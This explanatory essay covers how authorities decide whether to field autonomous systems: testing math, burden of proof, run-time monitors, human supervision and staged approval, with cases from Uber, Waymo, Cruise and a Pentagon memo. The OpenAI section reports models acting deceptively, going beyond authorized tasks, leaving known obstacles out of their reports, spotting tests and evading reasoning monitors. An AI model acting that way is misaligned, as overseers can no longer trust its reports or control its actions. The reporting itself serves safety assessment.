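An example shows when it is better to test a system before fielding it. Suppose an army could use a system for the next 24 months. Each month, a sound system would bring 10 units of benefit, and an unsound one would do 40 units of harm. Going without the system brings neither benefit nor harm. The authority believes the system is sound with probability q.

If the authority fields the system now, the average result per month is

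10q − 40(1 − q) = 50q − 40

This is positive only when q is above 0.8. At q = 0.7 the army loses 5 units a month on average, or 120 over the whole period.

The authority could instead spend six months on a test that passes 90 percent of sound systems and 20 percent of unsound ones, and field the system only if it passes. For simplicity, the test costs nothing apart from the delay. Over the remaining 18 months, the average result per month is

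0.9 × 10q − 0.2 × 40(1 − q) = 17q − 8

At q = 0.7 this comes to 3.9 units a month, or 70.2 in total.

| Probability that the system is sound | Field now | Test for six months first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −480 | −21.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −120 | +70.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +120 | +131.4 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +180 | +146.7 | 0 |

Testing is the best choice when q, the probability before testing that the system is sound, is between about 0.47 and 0.91. Below about 0.47, the system is so doubtful that even a pass would not justify fielding it. Above about 0.91, the army loses more by going six months without a system that is probably sound than it gains from the chance of catching an unsound one.

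The length of the test matters most to an authority that is already confident. At q = 0.9, the test is worth 7.3 units for each month that remains afterward, while fielding the system now is worth 120 units. Testing first is therefore better only if it takes less than about 7.6 months. At q = 0.7, the authority would otherwise refuse the system, so any test that ends before the 24 months are over is worth something.

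All of this value comes from the test. If the authority at q = 0.9 waits six months without testing and then fields the system, it gets 90 units instead of 120. Waiting for a poor test can be just as useless. At q = 0.7, if unsound systems pass 60 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, a system that passes still has only a 78 percent chance of being sound, so the authority should refuse it whatever the result.

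If the army would not use a weapon in the first six months anyway, the delay does no harm, and testing is the best choice for any q between about 0.47 and 0.97.

### When nobody can supply the probability

These calculations need a value for q, and when a system's trustworthiness is unknown, nobody has a firm basis for choosing one. Thirty clean trial runs of the supply truck do not provide that basis. A sound truck that failed once in 1,000 runs would complete thirty clean runs 97 percent of the time. An unsound truck that failed once in ten runs would do so 4 percent of the time, but one that failed once in fifty would do so 55 percent of the time. The authority's conclusion from the thirty runs should therefore depend on what it believed beforehand and how often it thinks an unsound truck would fail.

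| Belief before the trials that the truck is sound | How often an unsound truck would fail | Belief after thirty clean runs | Best choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 run in 10 | 96% | Field now |
| 50% | 1 run in 50 | 64% | Test first |
| 20% | 1 run in 10 | 85% | Test first |
| 20% | 1 run in 50 | 31% | Refuse |

Reasonable people could reach any of the three decisions from the same record, even if they agreed about the benefits and harms. They might also disagree about whether the trials resembled the sector where the truck would work.

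An authority that declines to estimate q still makes an assumption about it. If it accepts the payoffs in the example and fields the truck without a test, it is acting as though q were above 0.91. But it can choose a method that doesn't require an exact figure.

One method is to use a range for q. If the authority thinks q is between 0.5 and 0.9, testing is the best choice throughout that range. If the range runs from 0.3 to 0.95, each of the three choices is best somewhere in it, so the authority can't use the calculation to choose between them. The range is also a judgment, and people who want a particular decision can make it narrower than their evidence allows.

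Another method is to choose the option whose worst case does the least harm. An unsound system does 960 units of harm over 24 months if the authority fields it now, and an average of 144 if the authority tests it first. Refusal does no harm, so it is the safest choice. It would remain so even if a sound system brought a thousand units of benefit a month, or if only one system in a million were unsound. Applied strictly, the rule forbids almost anything that could do more harm than leaving it alone. Someone could also use the rule to justify fielding the system by naming a different worst case, such as losing a war for lack of it.

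The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a less extreme version in 1951, which compares choices by their regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best choice the authority could have made had it known whether the system was sound. Fielding the system now could leave the army 960 units worse off than refusing it would have. Refusing it could forgo 240 units, the full benefit of a sound system. Testing first could leave the army 78 units worse off than the best choice if the system is sound and 144 if it is unsound. Testing therefore has the smallest maximum regret. This version takes wrongful refusals into account without using q, but it gives no weight to evidence that one outcome is much more likely than the other.

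A legislature or ministry can also decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. American drugmakers have to show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it, so a new drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator generally has to find a defect before it can force a recall, so inconclusive evidence leaves a new car on the road.

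In the invented example, suppose the authority's range for q is 0.5 to 0.9. If the developer has the burden of proof, the authority refuses the system for now, because part of the range is below 0.8. If the objectors have the burden, the authority fields the system, because part of the range is above 0.8. If the system then passes the test, the range becomes 0.82 to 0.98, and the authority fields it under either rule. If it fails, the range becomes 0.11 to 0.53, and the authority refuses it under either rule. The burden of proof therefore matters mainly while the evidence is missing.

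Holding a system back also affects whether anyone collects the evidence. A developer who cannot sell an autonomous truck without a test has a strong reason to run one. Once the truck is in use, the developer has a reason not to look for faults, and soldiers or villagers who suspect a problem usually have neither the data nor the money to prove it. This favors placing the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best and can test it most cheaply.

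The main drawback is that some good systems will never meet the burden of proof. A rarely used weapon may be excellent, but the army might need hundreds of firings to show it. A rule can allow for this by requiring less proof when refusal would do more harm, as Isakov and colleagues recommend for deadly diseases. The rule also has to specify how much proof is enough, or the official in charge will decide.

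### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026 that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in testing and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), it had also become more persistent in completing tasks, an advantage that OpenAI had to weigh against the unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

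This decision was easier than the one about the truck with thirty clean runs, because OpenAI had direct evidence of bad behavior. In the invented example, failing the test reduces the probability that a system is sound from 0.9 to 0.53, so even an authority that was confident beforehand should refuse it.

Refusal also had few drawbacks, because OpenAI's customers could keep using the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The day after the announcement, OpenAI added a section to that model's safety report about "dots", always-on agents that run on it. A commander who refuses an autonomous truck, by contrast, has to keep sending drivers on routes where they may be ambushed.

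OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a new model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That may make training safer, but it doesn't show that the finished model behaves better with customers.

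The evidence on the new model's behavior is mixed. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

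If models are getting better at recognizing tests, a larger share of unsound models may pass them. The commentator thezvi therefore thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much test awareness affected the scores. The quoted results also compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much the faults that stopped the release had improved.

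OpenAI ran the internal tests, set the standard for passing and decided that GPT-6.1 had fallen short. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. Because OpenAI had a commercial reason to release its models, its refusal to release GPT-6.1 is fairly convincing, but its approval of GPT-6.2 is less so, particularly since outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same standard in November as in September. Publishing both models' scores on the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 would let them check.

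## Limiting a system to what the evidence covers

If nobody knows how an autonomous supply truck handles smoke, but there is good evidence that it works on clear days, a commander can approve it for clear days only. The truck can then do some useful work that a complete refusal would rule out, and the approval rests on tests that resemble its actual use. How much this helps depends on whether the truck can do enough useful work within the limits and whether there is a reliable way to keep it within them.

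### Choosing the limits

Suppose the truck might encounter four kinds of road, three levels of light, four kinds of weather and three ranges of speed, which makes 144 combinations. If testers could infer nothing about one combination from results in another, they would need 299 failure-free runs in each to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, or 43,056 runs in all. If the commander allows only paved roads, daylight, low speed, and dry weather or light rain, two combinations remain, and 598 runs are enough. Engineers can usually apply some evidence from one combination to another, so the real reduction would be smaller.

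| Limit | Example | Cases it removes | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | One fenced road between two depots | Villages, fords, oncoming traffic | Deliveries anywhere else |
| Time | Daylight only | Darkness, glare from headlights | Night runs, when the enemy sees less |
| Target type | A gun turret that fires only at drones | Decisions to fire at people or vehicles | Defense against soldiers on foot |
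| Speed | 20 kilometers per hour | Obstacles that a faster truck would see too late | Trips per day |
| Number | One truck on the road at a time | Encounters between trucks | Most of a convoy's capacity |

A time limit can also mean a short period of use. If a soldier checks a street and then switches the turret on for ten minutes, testers do not have to consider how it would behave after a market opened there at noon. Limiting the number of systems in use removes more cases than it may seem to, because ten trucks can meet in 45 different pairs. It also caps the total damage if the testers were wrong.

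Some limits reduce one danger but increase another. A truck limited to 20 kilometers per hour instead of 60 takes an hour rather than 20 minutes to cover a 20-kilometer route, so it is exposed to ambush for three times as long.

A limit is also useless if the truck can cross it undetected. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a simple light sensor can detect when it is too dark for a drone to fly, but subtler changes in the surroundings may be detectable only by software that compares several measurements. *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)*, a list of unsolved problems from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a British research center, includes how to identify a system's safe limits and how to bring it to safety before it reaches them.

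### How run-time assurance works

Engineers can build some limits into the machine. In run-time assurance, they accept that they cannot verify the software that normally controls it, and verify a simpler arrangement around that software instead. On the truck, it would work in four steps:

1. The learned driving software, which nobody has verified, proposes a speed and direction.
2. A verified monitor calculates whether the truck could still stop inside its boundary if it followed that proposal.
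3. If it could, the proposal goes to the wheels and brakes.
4. If it could not, the monitor switches control to a verified backup, which brakes in a straight line.

*GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating critical engineering work, traces this design to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, who called it Simplex. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup needs only a simple, verified way to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. It does not have to drive as well as the learned software. Ancel et al. (2022), writing about small drones, add that the monitor should be independent of the system it watches, simpler than that system, and less likely to fail.

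The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the truck is traveling straight at the boundary at 20 meters per second, or 72 kilometers per hour. The brakes take half a second to respond, and the truck covers 10 meters in that time. They then slow it by 5 meters per second every second. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, which here is

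20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 meters

The monitor must therefore start the backup at least 50 meters before the boundary. If it checks the truck's position ten times a second, the truck may travel 2 meters between checks, so the distance must be at least 52 meters. If the measured position may also be off by 5 meters, the distance must be at least 57 meters.

This margin reduces the usable space. In a yard 120 meters long, a truck that must begin braking 50 meters from either end can travel at full speed only in the middle 20 meters. At half that speed it needs 15 meters to stop, so it can hold that speed across the middle 90 meters.

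The design greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the learned software mistakenly heads for the boundary once in 100 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to stop the truck once in 10,000 such attempts. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the truck crosses the boundary once in a million hours. To show this by driving alone, testers would need about 3 million hours without a crossing. With run-time assurance, they could check the software's error rate in about 300 hours of driving and stage about 30,000 approaches to the boundary, most of them on a test bench. At one approach a minute, the bench tests would take about three weeks of round-the-clock running.

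The independence is an assumption, though, and it can fail under ordinary conditions. Mud might cause errors in the driving software and also weaken the brakes. If the truck slows by only 2.5 meters per second every second, it needs 90 meters to stop. A monitor that still starts braking 50 meters from the boundary would let the truck cross it at about 14 meters per second.

A system is verified only under stated assumptions, and engineers may verify different parts in different ways. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. The engineers proved mathematically that the monitors' code was correct, but relied on randomized tests to show that the monitors would not crash or use too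 much time and memory.

### What trials have shown

The longest experience with such limits comes from fighter aircraft, whose human pilots are also unverified controllers. An automatic system on the F-16 predicts when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force has used it since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Work on that system led NASA researchers to contribute to an industry standard practice, published in October 2017, for keeping the flight of autonomous drones within safe bounds.

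A newer version of the idea blends the two sources of commands instead of switching abruptly between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe trials on the X-62, a modified F-16 that an AI can fly. Many times a second, their software predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn. The closer that predicted path comes to a limit, the more weight the software gives to the backup. If the backup has a weight of 75 percent, for example, and the pilot asks to roll toward a boundary at 20 degrees per second while the backup asks to roll away at 10, the aircraft receives

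0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5

and rolls gently away.

Over five test flights in September 2024, a human pilot stood in for the AI and tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. All 14 tests succeeded by the team's criteria. The aircraft stayed above its floor of 18,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the software modeled. The software also took some control away well before the aircraft reached the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the software.

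As a reliability test, 14 successes in 14 attempts support only the claim that the system fails less than about 19 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence. The mathematical argument that the aircraft can always complete its backup turn is stronger evidence, but it depends on a simplified model that leaves out wind. Singletary also heads a company that develops such safety software, so independent trials would be useful, preferably with an AI at the controls.

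A system can depend less on a fixed model by correcting it as it operates. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a real drone through a canyon while unknown forces disturbed it. Their software learned those forces during the flight and adjusted its safety calculations. This let the learned controller do more and, they report, did not make the drone less safe. A truck could similarly update its estimated stopping distance each time it braked in mud, although its first stop in a new kind of mud would still rely on the old estimate.

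A backup can prevent a system from finishing its task, as experiments with a robot arm show. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), no fault-free run set off the monitor's alarm, and 83 of 180 faulty runs left the safe region when nothing intervened. When the alarm triggers a stop, the brakes lock the arm and it abandons its task. That is acceptable in a factory, but a truck that stops on the only road out of an ambush may be in more danger than one that drives on over its boundary. The army therefore has to judge whether a backup is safe in the place where it will be used.

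### What a monitor cannot check

The truck's boundary is a line on a map, and instruments can measure the truck's distance from it. The turret has no comparable boundary or measurement for its hardest task, determining whether the person in front of it is a combatant. The answer may depend on what the person is carrying or doing, or on whether they have just tried to surrender, which would protect them under the law of war.

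If engineers add a second learned classifier to check the first, they also have to show that the second is reliable, and it might make the same mistakes, such as taking a shovel for a rifle. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the monitor in their design because it could make the monitor's behavior impossible to verify.

Developers can try to replace a difficult judgment with a measurement that sensors can make. For example, a turret that fires only at small objects in the air never has to recognize a surrender. A turret that fires at anyone inside a fenced minefield relies on people to keep civilians out, so the evidence has to show that the fence and the warnings work. Simple physical criteria can still misidentify a target, as Patriot's did when it shot down a British Tornado, and a monitor that rechecked the same criteria would have approved the shot.

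A machine can also stay within every physical limit and still do the wrong job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this in a driving simulation by inserting random faults into high-level commands. Checking only the safety of the vehicle's movements did not keep it on the correct mission. The supply truck could likewise brake correctly at every boundary and deliver its ammunition to the wrong unit.

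The monitor's measurements can also be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a monitor and the system it watches may both fail if they share a satellite signal, or if their sensors work poorly in the same situations. Suppose an enemy transmits a false signal that makes the truck seem 60 meters farther from the boundary than it is. When the monitor calculates that 50 meters remain, the truck is already 10 meters past the boundary, and it comes to a stop 60 meters past it.

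Engineers can allow for random errors by adding a margin, but an enemy can choose an error larger than the margin. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on radio networks, argues that existing guarantees for run-time assurance assume that the monitor makes no errors or only random ones. Such a guarantee is little evidence of how the truck will behave near a capable jammer.

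### The Uber crash in Tempe

When no instrument can check a limit, developers often ask a person to watch the machine and intervene. They then also need evidence that this person is reliable. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a supervisor in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers Uber's limits and its supervisor as well as its software.

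Uber had limited the car to mapped routes, to 45 miles per hour, and to weather without heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the route limit by not starting anywhere else. The crash happened within all three limits, on a mapped route and a dry road at about 45 miles per hour. It was dark, but Uber had set no limit on darkness. Uber's test cars had traveled that route about 50,000 times, and its supervisors had reported people crossing away from crosswalks, yet the software could not predict that someone would. The company could have kept the car off such roads until the software improved, but it relied on the supervisor instead.

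The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid hard stops after false alarms, Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the supervisor took over. It did not alert the supervisor when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and the software began to slow it only gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

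Uber had also switched off the automatic emergency brakes that Volvo had built in, because their radar might have interfered with Uber's. Those brakes were close to the simple, separate backup that run-time assurance calls for. British testers later re-created the scene with a standard Volvo and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The supervisor had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

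The NTSB judged the supervisor's distraction to be the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little to keep supervisors attentive. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It recorded supervisors on camera but rarely reviewed the footage. One crash is not enough to tell how much of the failure was due to this supervisor's misconduct and how much was due to lapses that any supervisor would have had.

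### Attention during monitoring

Research on other supervisors suggests the problem is general. The NTSB's review of studies of simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation crashes supports Tate's point that people are bad at monitoring machines. They do worse when the machine rarely fails.

Supervision becomes less dependable as the software improves, because supervisors who rarely see a failure become less alert. Suppose a truck's software fails once in 100 hours and the supervisor catches nine failures in ten. The truck then has an uncaught failure once in 1,000 hours. If a new version fails only once in 1,000 hours, but the less alert supervisor catches only half the failures, the truck has an uncaught failure once in 2,000 hours. A commander who assumed that the supervisor was as alert as before would have expected one in 10,000 hours.

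Inattention also lengthens the delay in the braking calculation. If a supervisor looks away for five seconds and then takes another 1.5 seconds to brake, a truck moving at 20 meters per second travels 130 meters before it begins to slow and another 40 meters before it stops.

### When supervision does help

A supervisor needs enough warning to understand the problem and act. Uber's software gave its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any supervisor to use. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes software that predicts violations of safety limits, so that a test pilot has time to abandon the maneuver.

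The supervisor also needs to stay involved and have few other duties. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, and the one in the driver's seat had only to watch the road and take over. Uber limited that person to four hours per shift and installed a camera system that sounded an alert whenever they looked away for several seconds. It also switched Volvo's emergency brakes back on. The NTSB said the changes to supervision had begun to address the problem, but it did not report how often the new supervisors missed a failure.

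Supervision is safer when the machine does nothing harmful unless a person acts. A turret that fires unless a soldier stops it will shoot the wrong person if the soldier is distracted, whereas one that needs the soldier's approval will not fire. But soldiers can start approving shots out of habit, and approval takes time. A missile traveling a kilometer per second and first detected 10 kilometers away leaves 10 seconds for the soldier to recognize it and approve the shot, and for the interceptor to reach it.

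Testers can measure supervisors as they would any other component. Aerospace Testing International reports that NASA and the aircraft company Wisk recorded response times, workload and situational awareness during trials of a remote supervision system. To show that truck supervisors miss fewer than 1 failure in 100, an army could stage 299 failures without warning and check that the supervisors caught them all. With one staged failure per shift, 20 supervisors would need about 15 shifts each. The results would still overstate how well they perform if real failures came once a year, because people who expect a fault every shift keep looking for one.

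### When jamming or combat breaks the limits

An enemy can deliberately disrupt the truck's operating conditions. If jamming cuts off its satellite signal, the truck can estimate its position by counting wheel turns. If that estimate drifts by 1 percent of the distance driven, it may be wrong by 50 meters after 5 kilometers. The monitor would then have to start braking 100 meters before the boundary instead of 50, and the usable area would keep shrinking as the error grew, until the truck had to stop. Landmarks or buried markers could correct the estimate, but the enemy might destroy them.

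Jamming can also cut the radio link between a turret and the soldier who supervises it. If the turret keeps firing, it does so without the supervision its approval depended on. If it stops, the enemy can disable it by jamming the link. Similarly, an enemy who learned that the truck's monitor stops it in poor visibility could halt it with smoke. The authority has to choose between these outcomes before the battle, and the chosen response needs its own tests, because stopping, turning back and handing control to a person can each fail.

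Commanders under attack will also want to ignore the limits, as Patriot crews did in 1991 when they turned to automatic mode to keep up with ballistic missiles. Those crews may well have been right. But if nobody has tested a truck approved only for daylight at night, its approval does not support a commander's decision to send it out then. The Army can prepare by specifying who may override each limit, how many trucks that person may risk and for how long. It can also test the most likely breaches, such as driving in the first hour of darkness, before a commander has to order one.

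## Approving in stages and learning from use

An army needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that its supply truck fails less than once in 10,000 runs. Two trucks that each make ten runs a day would take about four years. A hundred trucks would take a month, but the army wants the evidence before it decides whether to field that many.

The usual approach is to approve a limited use first, which requires less confidence in the system. A commander who sends one autonomous truck along a closed road for a month needs only enough confidence for that trial, not enough to run a hundred trucks for ten years. If nothing goes wrong, the record supports a somewhat larger trial, which can then support a larger one.

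Small trials limit how often accidents can happen, but not how bad each one can be. A single truck loaded with ammunition can kill many people if it drives into a market, so the first stage needs a site away from people as well as a small fleet.

### How much more use a clean record supports

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a fleet can grow in this way. They calculate the chance that a vehicle will get through a stated amount of further use without a mishap (either any accident or only a serious one), rather than trying to prove that it is safe for life.

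The assessor starts with a probability P that the vehicle has no dangerous design fault, so that its software would never cause a mishap. If it does have a fault, each trip carries some unknown chance q of a mishap. After n trips without one, the chance that the next m trips will also be free of mishaps is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Nobody knows q, so the method, another form of conservative Bayesian inference, uses whichever value gives the worst forecast. A large q would probably have caused a mishap already, and a tiny one is unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst value lies in between. Suppose P is 0.9 and the assessor wants to look five times as far ahead as the record goes back. The worst q is one that gives a faulty vehicle a 70 percent chance of surviving the first n trips, and therefore about a 12 percent chance of surviving six times as many. The forecast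 is

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.94

One clean year therefore supports 94 percent confidence in the next five, if the fleet stays the same size and nothing else changes.

The distance an assessor can look ahead depends heavily on P.

| Further use, as a multiple of past clean use | Prior confidence needed to be 95% sure of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
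| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the last row, the record adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence, because the assessor was already about 95 percent sure before the first trip. An assessor who starts out 50 percent sure can increase total experience by only a fifth at each step, so going from one truck-month to a hundred takes 26 steps, compared with three for an assessor who starts out 92 percent sure.

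### A test fleet that grows from one car to nine

Bishop and colleagues apply the method to test cars that each drive 10,000 kilometers a month. The decision maker is 80 percent confident that the cars cause no more than one accident in 100 million kilometers, and wants 90 percent confidence that the test fleet will have no accidents. Over a short test, an accident rate that low is nearly the same as zero, because the chance of an accident in 100 car-months is at most 1 percent. With these figures, each car-month without an accident justifies three more car-months of testing.

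| Month | Cars on the road | Clean car-months so far | Further car-months supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 onward | 9 | 13 | 39 |

Nine cars take about 4.3 months to use up the 39 car-months, and the allowance keeps growing while they drive.

The car starts its first month with no driving record. Under the method's worst-case assumptions, the chance of an accident that month could be as high as 20 percent, twice what the decision maker will tolerate afterward, so the car should spend the month somewhere an accident would hurt nobody. The total risk over all the stages also stays at about 20 percent or less, because only a faulty design causes accidents and the decision maker puts the chance of a faulty design at 20 percent.

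A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster than a fleet of constant size. In another of the paper's examples, five vehicles work on a closed site for two years, and each clean vehicle-month supports five more, so the same five vehicles could continue for ten years. If a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the same allowance lasts about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the allowance never falls below about 15 months. A one-year approval can therefore permit very different amounts of risk depending on how fast the fleet grows, and a limit in vehicle-months would be more exact.

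The method stops working after the first mishap, which destroys all the confidence it had built up. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a strong sign that something is wrong, but too harsh later. If a car really does cause one accident in 100 million kilometers, a fleet has about a 10 percent chance of an accident in its first 10 million and a 50 percent chance in its first 70 million. The researchers therefore recommend the method for machines on simple, protected sites and for cars in their first months on public roads.

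It also needs an honest value of P, and a developer who wants to start driving has a reason to overstate it. Approval before use has the same weakness. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear plant in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* as evidence that even thorough and costly assessments can be wrong. Authorities therefore have reason to watch a new system closely in use, even if they thought the evidence for approval was complete.

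### Staged approval in the Army and in California

The U.S. Army can release equipment to its units before it meets every requirement. Under a conditional release, units get the equipment while the program office follows a plan with dates for correcting each shortfall. Under an urgent release, a particular command gets the equipment quickly to meet an operational need, after the Army has assessed the known hazards and the command has accepted them.

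Both procedures suit known shortfalls better than unknown ones. A plan can schedule new axles for delivery by March, but it can't list a behavior that nobody has seen. The plan also depends on what the program office chooses to disclose, as the Army's request to release the new Patriot software showed.

California approves driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles grants one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for public use. The Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. The state can limit a permit to certain roads, speeds and weather, and can suspend it.

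California's stages control how much the public is exposed to self-driving cars, but companies have not needed statistical proof of safety to move up a stage. The state's 2025 draft rules called for at least 50,000 miles of driving at each testing stage. If a car drives that far without a crash, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it crashes less than once every 17,000 miles or so. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. The requirement would therefore screen out very unsafe cars, but would still let through many that crash much more often than human drivers do.

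### The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum

The Pentagon adopted staged approval for counter-drone systems on September 28, 2026, when Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that applies to them whether or not they are autonomous. It covers a soldier's hand-held jammer as well as a turret that picks its own targets. According to the official release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum leaves existing rules on using these systems unchanged and doesn't authorize compromises to safety.

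Officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Units can then use a system while others finish the longer-term paperwork. The rule assumes that testing provides some evidence about the risk, so it shouldn't apply to a turret whose behavior around civilians nobody has examined. But "manageable" leaves room for judgment, and an official under pressure could call a risk manageable on the basis of thirty test runs without a failure.

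According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum also requires approvers to use existing documentation when another service, command or federal agency has already cleared a component or produced a relevant test result, to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This could save months of duplicate testing. But relying on earlier work is sound only where the new site resembles the old one in whatever affects safety, since a jammer that was harmless on a desert range may interfere with aircraft landing beside a base.

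An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's coordinating body for counter-drone work. If an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" under a version dated November 5. The correction concerned which Pentagon lawyers handle the legal reviews.

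These records could reveal wrongful refusals, which usually go unrecorded. If an official denies a base a jammer and a drone then attacks the base, investigators will have the official's reasons. But the published accounts don't describe a similar report for an approval that leads to harm. An official who doubts a system therefore has to defend a refusal in writing, and may find it easier to approve. Requiring signed reasons for both decisions, and later comparing them with what happened, would remove that bias and show whether officials judge risk well.

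### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the largest public record of staged use. It opened its service one area at a time, often to employees first, and began taking the public onto freeways only in late 2025, after years on city streets.

In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars were in 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury, with an uncertainty range of 39 to 99 percent, and in 92 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The company later reported similar results for 127 million miles through September 2025, and its cars have driven many more miles since.

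The comparison has two weaknesses. Federal rules make Waymo report even small crashes, but police records miss many crashes by human drivers, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. If they estimated too many, Waymo looks safer than it is. Police records miss few serious crashes, so those figures depend less on the estimate. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. That makes it a fair standard for deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries overall, but the comparison doesn't show that they are safer than a sober driver in a new car.

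Waymo's employees also chose the method and wrote the study. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo co-authors, used different data and reached a similar result. It found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have generated. Because the two sources of data have different gaps, it is hard to attribute the whole benefit to counting errors.

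The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to establish its death rate. At the national rate RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in four chance of driving that distance without a death.

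A large fleet can also fail in ways that a small one would not. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the staff were overloaded and cars blocked intersections. A trial with five cars would not have caused this. The bootstrapping calculation misses such failures because it treats each trip as independent. An authority should therefore test the shared parts of a service, such as its remote staff and radio network, at the size planned for the next stage.

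### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, owned by General Motors, had passed through the same California stages as Waymo. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected. The fire department had logged more than 50 cases in which driverless cars got in its way, but most did not count as crashes because nothing was hit.

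Less than two months later, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident, and the company later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

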